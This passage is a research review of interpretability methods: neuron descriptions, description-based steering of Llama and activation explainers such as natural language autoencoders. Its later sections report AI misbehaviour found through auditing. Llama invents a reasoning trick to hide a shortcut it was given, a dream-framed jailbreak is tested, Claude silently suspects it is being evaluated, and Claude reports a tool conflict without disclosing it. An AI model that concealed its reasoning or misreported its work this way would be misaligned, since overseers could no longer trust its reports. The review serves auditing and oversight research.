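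| Prompts | Number | Share of neurons with an ethics label | Median rank of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic dilemmas, policy and questions about ethics | 17 | 5.1% | 9 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 6 | 5.7% | 9 |
| Trolley problem with different mechanisms | 15 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Trolley problem with different people | 16 | 5.3% | 3 |

The share of ethics-related neurons hardly varies, but they rank higher in the trolley prompts. There, they are about four times as common among the ten highest-scoring neurons as in the whole list.

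The 5% figure means little without a comparison. Dasdan and colleagues used only moral prompts, and a question about cooking might also produce 5%. An easy first check would be to run their word list over all 917,504 descriptions in Transluce's database. If about 5% of those also match, the overall share would not be evidence of anything specific to moral prompts.

The difference in rank is more interesting, but much of it comes from one neuron. The description of neuron 3837 in layer 16 mentions ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, and the neuron is in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues removed its ethics label, the median ranks rose from 3 to 6 and 7, and the fourfold concentration at the top fell to about twofold. It's reasonable to count this neuron because its description fits the trolley problem very well, but then the finding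 is mostly that Llama has a neuron for this kind of dilemma, which is narrower than a general increase in ethical processing.

The ranks also vary between runs. The lever message appears in two of the sets, differing only in spacing. The first ethics-related neuron ranked fourth in one run and second in the other, and the two runs shared only six of their top ten neurons. Each prompt had only one usable run for each of Monitor's two views, because the service was too unstable to repeat them.

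It also isn't clear whether the neurons responded to the dilemma or to Llama's answer. Monitor pools activity over the whole conversation, and the data Dasdan and colleagues collected don't include the token on which each neuron fired. A neuron for ethical dilemmas could rank near the top because Llama used the word "utilitarian" in its reply.

The main limit is that labels and ranks don't show what caused Llama's verdict. A neuron can rank high without affecting the verdict. A neuron with a medical or legal description may also carry information that a good moral judgment needs, so a share of 5% doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part. In the 31 trolley replies, Llama recommended intervening 19 times, recommended against it once and made no definite recommendation 11 times. These replies come from different runs than the neuron rankings, so they can't be matched to the rankings.

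### Whether Monitor is still available

Monitor's code is public under the permissive MIT licence, but Transluce doesn't seem to be developing it much. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository, *observatory*, to 31 October 2024, about a week after Transluce published the neuron descriptions. In August 2026, Transluce still featured it prominently on its GitHub page, which showed that it was last updated on 16 March 2026. Docent, Transluce's tool for examining records of what AI agents did, was updated on 28 July, and the code for ADAG was updated in April. Dasdan and colleagues could still consult *observatory* in October 2026.

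The public website is less reliable. Dasdan and colleagues collected data from all 54 prompts, but they needed several attempts because the site became unstable under sustained automated traffic. Anyone planning a larger study would do better to run their own copy, which the published code allows. They could then also record the token on which each neuron fired and keep the filter version constant. The linter would still depend on OpenAI, whose models name the clusters and embed the descriptions.

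## Steering a model by searching neuron descriptions

Monitor also lets users change Llama's behaviour without knowing in advance which neurons to change. A user types a phrase such as "bible verses", and Monitor finds the neurons with the closest descriptions and weakens or strengthens them while Llama runs. In Transluce's report on Monitor, Meng, Huang and colleagues tried this on a well-known mistake, Llama's claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8.

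### From a phrase to new activations

Each search result is one polarity of one neuron. Monitor clamps its activation, which means replacing it with a fixed value:

new activation = strength × extreme quantile

The extreme quantile is the same one Monitor uses to rank neurons. Monitor makes the change only where the activation's sign matches the polarity the search found.

Suppose the positive side of a neuron matches the query and its extreme quantile is 5. At strength 0, an activation of 4 becomes 0, while an activation of −2 stays the same because the description doesn't cover the negative side. At strength 0.5, activations of 1 and 4 both become 2.5, so "strengthening" can weaken a neuron that is already very active.

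By default, Monitor sets 500 neurons to zero to suppress a concept and clamps 50 at a strength of 0.5 to promote one. The difference makes sense because zeroing a nearly inactive neuron does almost nothing, while raising it to half its extreme value can change it a lot. Users can apply the clamp at every token or only at tokens they select.

The search always returns 500 neurons, however many good matches exist, so the list for a narrow concept may include many loosely related neurons. It also relies on input-side descriptions, which did little better than chance in the steering test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. But that test steered one neuron at a time, and steering hundreds of neurons with similar descriptions together may have a more predictable effect.

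### Removing the Bible from a sum

When Llama compared 9.8 with 9.11, the linter's clusters of active neurons included ones related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. These associations could explain why Llama mistakenly treated 9.11 as larger, since 9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as dates or verses.

To test this, Meng and colleagues gave Llama 1,280 comparisons and removed different sets of neurons:

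| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| "Bible verses" | 76% |
| Several concepts combined | 79% in the report's table, 77% in its text |

Llama answered 55% of the questions correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the Bible neurons led to about 270 more correct answers, far too many to be luck. The disagreement about the combined set doesn't matter much, because the other concepts added only one to three points either way.

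This is good evidence that the search found neurons that affect the answer. It doesn't establish that Llama was processing decimals as Bible verses, and Meng and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Removing the neurons may simply have reduced distractions. The neurons may also be polysemantic, so their effect on the answer could come from something unrelated to the Bible.

The second possibility is quite plausible, because Choi and colleagues had found "bible" neurons that were active on unrelated text. If a "bible verses" neuron also responds to any two numbers with a separator between them, its description covers only the most striking part of what it does.

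Meng and colleagues also warn of overfitting, because they found the concepts using examples that they also used for evaluation. Choosing the best of a few concepts could inflate the accuracy slightly but is unlikely to produce a gain of 21 points. However, the same neurons may not help with other numbers or another wording of the question.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Removing 500 random neurons is a weak control because most neurons are probably close to zero on a question about two numbers, so removing them changes little. A better control would remove neurons that are just as active on the question but whose descriptions are about another subject, such as chemistry or sports. If that raised accuracy as much, the distraction explanation would look right.

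If the Bible explanation is right, removing the neurons should help Llama compare 9.8 and 9.11, where verse order and decimal order disagree, but not 9.3 and 9.5, where they agree. Removing them should also make Llama worse at saying which of two verses comes later. Strengthening them should cause the mistake in comparisons that Llama normally gets right.

To test whether any of the 500 neurons are polysemantic, an experimenter could remove them in small groups, find the few that matter most, and check how those respond to decimals in texts unrelated to religion.

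The model's guessing habits could also have changed. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparisons between numbers in different notations, with one solved example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were. If removing neurons made Llama 3.1 prefer the shorter number, it would do better on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 without understanding decimals any better. Splitting the results by the order and length of the numbers would show whether this happened.

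### Tokens, strings and prompt formats

Other researchers explain the mistake without mentioning the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it may compare the last tokens and treat 9.11 as larger because 11 is larger than 9. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds that models judge the similarity of numbers partly by value and partly by how many characters differ, as if the numbers were strings.

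These explanations are compatible with the steering result. Splitting 9.11 at the decimal point could make it look like a Bible verse. The tokenization and Bible explanations predict errors on the same pairs, so we can't tell them apart from a list of Llama's mistakes.

The results in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) are harder to fit with either explanation. Sandoval asked the same Llama model "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" and found that the answer depended on the prompt format. The model was wrong in 95% to 100% of runs with the chat format and always right with a plainer one. In the question-and-answer format, it got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong but correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. A model that read decimals as Bible verses should have got all of these wrong.

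Sandoval reports fixing the mistake by copying the output of layer 10's attention block from a run with the good format. He also tried steering eight MLP neurons that were unusually active in the bad format, but this failed. The failure doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues' result, because they removed hundreds of neurons and chose them by description.

There are reasons to be cautious about the preprint, though. Its main text reports that the question-and-answer format always produces the wrong answer, but an appendix gives a prompt in that format as the one that always works. Sandoval also claims that the repair succeeds whenever the mistake occurs, yet it failed on 10.9 and 10.11. The 1,000 runs per format used a setting that removes randomness, so they are much closer to one observation than to 1,000. The basic point about prompt formats would be easy to check, and anyone repeating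 the Bible experiment should use several formats.

### Two demonstrations and an anecdote

Meng and colleagues also steered Llama at selected tokens. In an example with two characters, Alice and Bob, they applied a concept at one character's tokens, which changed how Llama treated that character but not the other. A prompt can do this too, but the example suggests that Llama keeps some information about each character at that character's own tokens. The demonstration did not measure how often the method works.

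In another demonstration, neurons indicated knowledge that Llama did not state in its answer. This could be useful for auditing a model. In its launch announcement, Transluce said it wanted to search for cases where features related to deception are active but the output shows no sign of deception.

It is hard to tell unstated knowledge from a loose association. A neuron described as relating to computer security might be active because the model has learned that a person works in the field, or because the name resembles one that often appears there. A systematic test would include questions about invented people and count how often the active neurons' descriptions suggested knowledge about them. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* takes a more measurable approach by training classifiers on hidden layers to recover the correct answer to comparisons that the model gets wrong in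 words. Even a successful classifier only shows that the information is present, and the model may be unable to use it.

A reader who commented on Transluce's announcement described a fix similar to the one for 9.11. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter R. The reader found active clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two. This is a good example of how someone might use Monitor, but a single corrected answer is weak evidence, since many small changes to a model can flip an uncertain answer.

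### Neurons, features and plain prompts

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. The model answers ordinary instructions while a steering method tries to bring in a concept such as baseball. GPT-4o rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

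An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the question.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and SAE features did worse than several simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels partly explain the features' poor results. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. Steering with features labelled this way worked about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, on several of the sites, but still not as well as prompting.

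The comparison favors the features in some ways. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all of them. The new labels were also simpler, which helped prompting too. But even with the original Neuronpedia labels, the features their pipeline selected steered better than random ones, so choosing features carefully evidently matters.

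This is encouraging for steering by description because it means a label based on inputs can be good enough to find a unit with the right effect. The labels came from people's tags and had to separate tagged posts from untagged ones, which is a much stricter test than matching the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

There is less evidence about neurons. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) argues that SAE features are better for changing a model's language because one neuron can contribute to several features. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measured comparison. The blog post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that a small set of neurons can reliably steer Gemma 2 2B. It ranks neurons by the difference in their activation between two similar prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the chosen output. The author calls the results highly experimental, but they are consistent with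 Arora and colleagues' success in steering the capital-city neuron L23/N8079. In both cases, the researchers chose neurons by their estimated effect rather than by searching descriptions.

None of these studies compares Monitor's search with the alternatives on the same task. For the decimal problem, the obvious baselines are telling the model to treat the numbers as decimals and steering a set of 500 neurons chosen by attribution. If the instruction also raised accuracy to 76%, steering would still be useful for studying the mistake, but there would be little reason to use it as a fix.

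### Side effects

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had studied such damage while trying to reduce social bias. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the Anthropic study found that the model's abilities got worse outside a certain range of steering strengths, that steering affected subjects the researchers had not targeted, and that some features' effects did not match the contexts that activated them.

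Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report such a mismatch in a small Qwen model, where one feature's label described disclaimers, such as the model saying that it is an AI. Amplifying the feature eventually removed the disclaimers, and at a moderate strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher, so testing at only one strength would have missed part of this effect.

Their experiment on steering several features at once is more relevant to Monitor, which changes hundreds of neurons together. They suppressed three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when they suppressed any one feature, but suppressing all three turned some of these texts into sentence templates with placeholders. A detector flagged 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model equally far in random directions.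 They found the same kind of difference in Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The Bible experiment needs this kind of control, in which the random changes are as large as the targeted ones. The pushes were about as large as the residual stream, so zeroing 500 neurons would probably do less damage. But the result shows that even if testing neurons one at a time finds no harm, removing all of them may not be safe.

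Side effects are also common when the steering vector comes from examples of a behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours it tested on three models. Steering Gemma 3 4B to show more initiative changed 36 other behaviours. Many of these side effects were part of a general shift between long, detailed answers and short ones. Steering with random directions hardly changed the scores.

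Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering is possible within a fixed limit on the damage. He tested seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, on four models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The steering direction is the average difference between activations on answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't, so it needs no neuron descriptions. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of data, froze them, and then tested them on new data. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and if accuracy on three general benchmarks stayed within the limit:

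| Largest allowed loss of accuracy | Settings that passed on new data |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The test uses the pessimistic end of a confidence interval, so some failures at the one-point limit may reflect the small number of questions rather than real damage. The changes in behaviour carried over very well to new data, which suggests that the main difficulty is steering the model without harming its other abilities. Even settings that passed could harm abilities outside the three benchmarks, and they did not always have the same effect when the model wrote freely.

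Monitor's decimal experiment could follow the same procedure. Researchers would use some comparisons to choose the concept, the number of neurons and the steering strength, then test those choices on new numbers and prompt formats. They would also check whether Llama can still do ordinary arithmetic and answer questions about general knowledge and, because of the neurons involved, the Bible.

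## Explainers that read internal activity directly

Monitor labels the activity in a conversation with phrases that an explainer wrote in advance, from other texts. A newer group of explainers instead receives a vector from inside the subject model, either the model's activations at some token or the direction of a single unit, without any exemplars.

A language model can take such a vector as input because it already turns every token into a vector before its first layer. The experimenter writes an ordinary prompt containing a placeholder token and replaces the placeholder's vector with the one from the subject model. The explainer then answers in words. Without training, its answers are poor because it has never received a middle-layer vector in place of a token's vector. The methods differ mainly in what they train the explainer to produce.

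### Answering questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained on questions with known answers. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure, a commercial language model wrote instructions for a chatbot, along with questions and answers about their effect. One instruction was to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. Pan and colleagues recorded the subject model's activations in the resulting conversation, then fine-tuned a second model, the decoder, to minimise

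loss = −log p(answer | activations, question)

For the question of how the assistant engages the user, the target answer mentions paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

This only works for conversations where somebody already knows the answer, so the decoder has to generalise to the questions people most want to ask, such as whether a model is hiding something. *Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises earlier decoders for being trained and tested too narrowly, and trains its own on more varied tasks. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint.

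The question can also lead the decoder to make something up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained decoders of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one decoder produced a confident but made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was, which was unrelated to the case.

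### Describing a feature from its direction

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer on the task closest to neuron description. The explainer receives the direction of one dictionary feature in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, along with the layer number, and is trained to describe which inputs activate that feature. The features come from Llama Scope's large dictionaries, and the training targets are the features' existing labels on Neuronpedia.

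Li and colleagues held back 1,550 features for testing. A judge model compared each new description with the Neuronpedia label on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator, trained by Transluce's recipe on Neuronpedia labels, also used the description to predict activations on web text. For a harder test, they gave the explainers whole activation vectors, and differences between activations on pairs of factual sentences, and scored the descriptions with the simulator again:

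| Explainer | Match with label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations | Simulation score, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject model | 0.762 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.770 | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.741 | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.703 | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five | 0.401 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.210 |
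| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.585 | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.185 |
| Neuronpedia label | 1 | 0.433 | – | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, because a trained copy of the subject model explains it better than other models do. But Llama-3-8B, the subject model's previous version, did just as well. The advantage seems to come from representing things in a similar way to the subject, and Li and colleagues themselves found that this similarity predicts performance. The 70B model's vectors have a different length from the subject's, so it needs a linear map between the two models' activation spaces. Training this map beforehand to match the two models' activations raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 0.126 to the 0.338 in the table.

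The trained explainer also scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels. That's plausible, but the simulator learned from labels in the same style and might be biased toward that style.

The more useful result is that the method needs little training data. Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores when trained on 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the total. This is roughly as good as using the description of the most similar feature in the full training set. A lab could pay for a small number of careful descriptions and have a trained explainer write the rest. The explainer generates one short description per feature, while Transluce's method generates and scores 25 candidates.

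It isn't clear that this approach would work for neurons. In early experiments by Li and colleagues, the explainers performed poorly on features from parts of the model other than the residual stream.

They also trained models to predict the results of experiments. For example, they gave Qwen3-8B "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed from France to Italy. The explainer had to predict the outcome from the inserted vector. In another task it had to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right:

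| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The large gap on hints is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. In that task, the explainer receives the question and the hint as text, with no activation vector, so a copy of Qwen could simply answer the question as Qwen would.

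### Sixteen concepts and a decoder

A decoder like LatentQA's gives an answer with no indication of what in the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to fix this. Several of them had worked on Transluce's neuron database. They put an encoder between the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the decoder:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

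Here a is the residual stream vector at layer 15. W_enc has 32,768 rows, one for each concept, so W_enc · a + b measures how strongly each concept is present. TopK keeps the 16 largest values, and W_emb turns them back into a vector for the decoder, which is a fine-tuned copy of Llama. The encoder never receives the question as input, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Training needs no labels at first. Huang and colleagues cut web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder turns the activations from the middle piece into concepts, and the decoder has to predict the last piece:

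loss = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

where sₜ is token t of the last piece. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as marital status.

When Huang and colleagues trained on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing. They fixed this by adding a term to the loss that pushes unused concepts towards current activations. They scored descriptions of the concepts with Transluce's simulator. The scores rose with more training text but levelled off after about 100 million tokens. Below 36 million tokens, the concepts scored higher than SAE features trained on the same text, but SAEs with 50 active features later overtook them. On questions about gender and age, which the researchers had kept out of the fine-tuning, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder from 36 million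 tokens onwards.

Huang and colleagues also tested the decoder on things Llama doesn't report about itself. They asked Llama for prime numbers such as the 9,973rd and included the answer in the prompt as a secret shortcut. When they asked afterwards how it had found the number, Llama tended to make up a clever trick, while the decoder's output often mentioned the shortcut. In a jailbreak that presents a harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method.

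However, the decoder did best on the prime numbers when the experimenters removed the encoder and gave the decoder the full activations. This change also more than tripled its score on one of the three jailbreaks. So on some tasks, the most accurate version has no list of concepts to inspect. The 16-concept version improved with more training, so training it longer may narrow the gap.

The list is also less conclusive evidence than it first appears. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal contexts, and Huang and colleagues count this as independent support. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many kinds of prompts. Without a count for harmless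 requests, 48 out of 50 is hard to interpret.

### Turning an activation into text and back

The decoders so far learn from answers, labels or upcoming text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the activation itself as the target. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives one residual stream vector h and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises

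error = |h − ĥ|²

The hope is that the verbalizer can score well only by writing down what the activation contains. But the formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs produced gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this stage, the autoencoders explain 30% to 40% of the variance in activations. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer then writes several explanations of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that bring ĥ closer to h, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting style. This raises the variance explained to between 60% and 80%.

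Editing an explanation can change the model's output in predictable ways. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

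Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one explanation that mentioned a test, and in seven of those ten evaluations Claude never wrote about being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts had such explanations, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered Claude towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. This is fairly good evidence that the explanations reflect something real, although, as the researchers say, the percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believes it is in a test.

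In another test, an auditing agent had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. With the autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The choice of layer mattered a lot, as the output of an autoencoder for a layer two thirds of the way through the model included some of the individual behaviours but never the root cause.

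### Invented details

The explanations contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text that produced the activation. In one of their reruns, an explanation for a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

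The same explanations are still informative. A judge model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. Some "unsupported" claims may also describe the activation correctly, since a model can expect or infer things that the text doesn't state, but wrong names are errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. They also found that the rate of false claims barely changed during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, an index combining false claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved.

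Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training target is the problem, because a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which changed one claim in each explanation to a false one, supports them. The altered text still identified the right activation from 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the original. The false claim added only 0.06 degrees to the reconstruction error, while an explanation of a different activation added 23.86. The reconstructor therefore can't be used to check individual claims.

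Lek and colleagues illustrate a second weakness with a small example. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, so the best guess has the same expected error, 2, as with no explanation. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, so that ruling out "up" and "down" can help. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in false claims.

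Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead added a judge that rewards true claims about the text. Using the judge only briefly at the end of training substantially improved accuracy, but using it throughout made the explanations vague. Given a notice from a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards, the ordinary autoencoder placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the judge described an academic event, probably at a university.

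A judge like this can check claims about the text but not claims about why the model did something. To test claims about why, Bazzani and Mossing collected wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, some caused by a misleading hint and some not, and measured how well the two kinds could be told apart from the explanations. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

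### Compared with a stored database

Transluce's database and the newer explainers suit different uses:

| Method | Work for each query | Coverage | Depends on the current text | Evidence for a user to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored neuron descriptions | lookup | every MLP neuron | no | exemplars |
| Li and colleagues' explainer | one short description | residual stream directions | only for whole activations | none built in |
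| LatentQA | one answer | usually one layer | yes | none built in |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | one answer | one layer | yes | active concepts and their descriptions |
| Natural language autoencoder | about 500 generated tokens per activation | usually one layer | yes | the source text, for claims about it |

Autoencoders take by far the most compute to query. Covering a 700-token conversation would require generating about 350,000 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the compute needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text, which works for information spread over many tokens but dilutes anything present at only one. Training is less of an obstacle. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours, compared with 2,891 GPU hours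 for scoring the candidates for Transluce's database.

The database of neuron descriptions covers only MLP neurons, while a residual stream vector also includes what the attention blocks have added so far. But a verbalizer trained on one layer can miss information that is easy to read only at another. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, it got better at detecting concepts injected at an early layer.

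Reading the current activation also helps with polysemantic neurons like the "bible" ones, whose stored descriptions stay the same whatever the text. A verbalizer's input is the whole vector at a token, so on a question about decimals, the rest of the activity can show that the text is about numbers. But the user no longer gets exemplars. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a claim, and that the verbalizer might add its own conclusions.

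Predictive Concept Decoders come closest to having both, but their evidence can need a lot of interpretation. In one example, the decoder had to identify that Llama had inferred the user was a man, and the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

Users of an autoencoder have to find the evidence elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The auditors then traced the reply with an attribution graph and found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was already active while Claude read the question.
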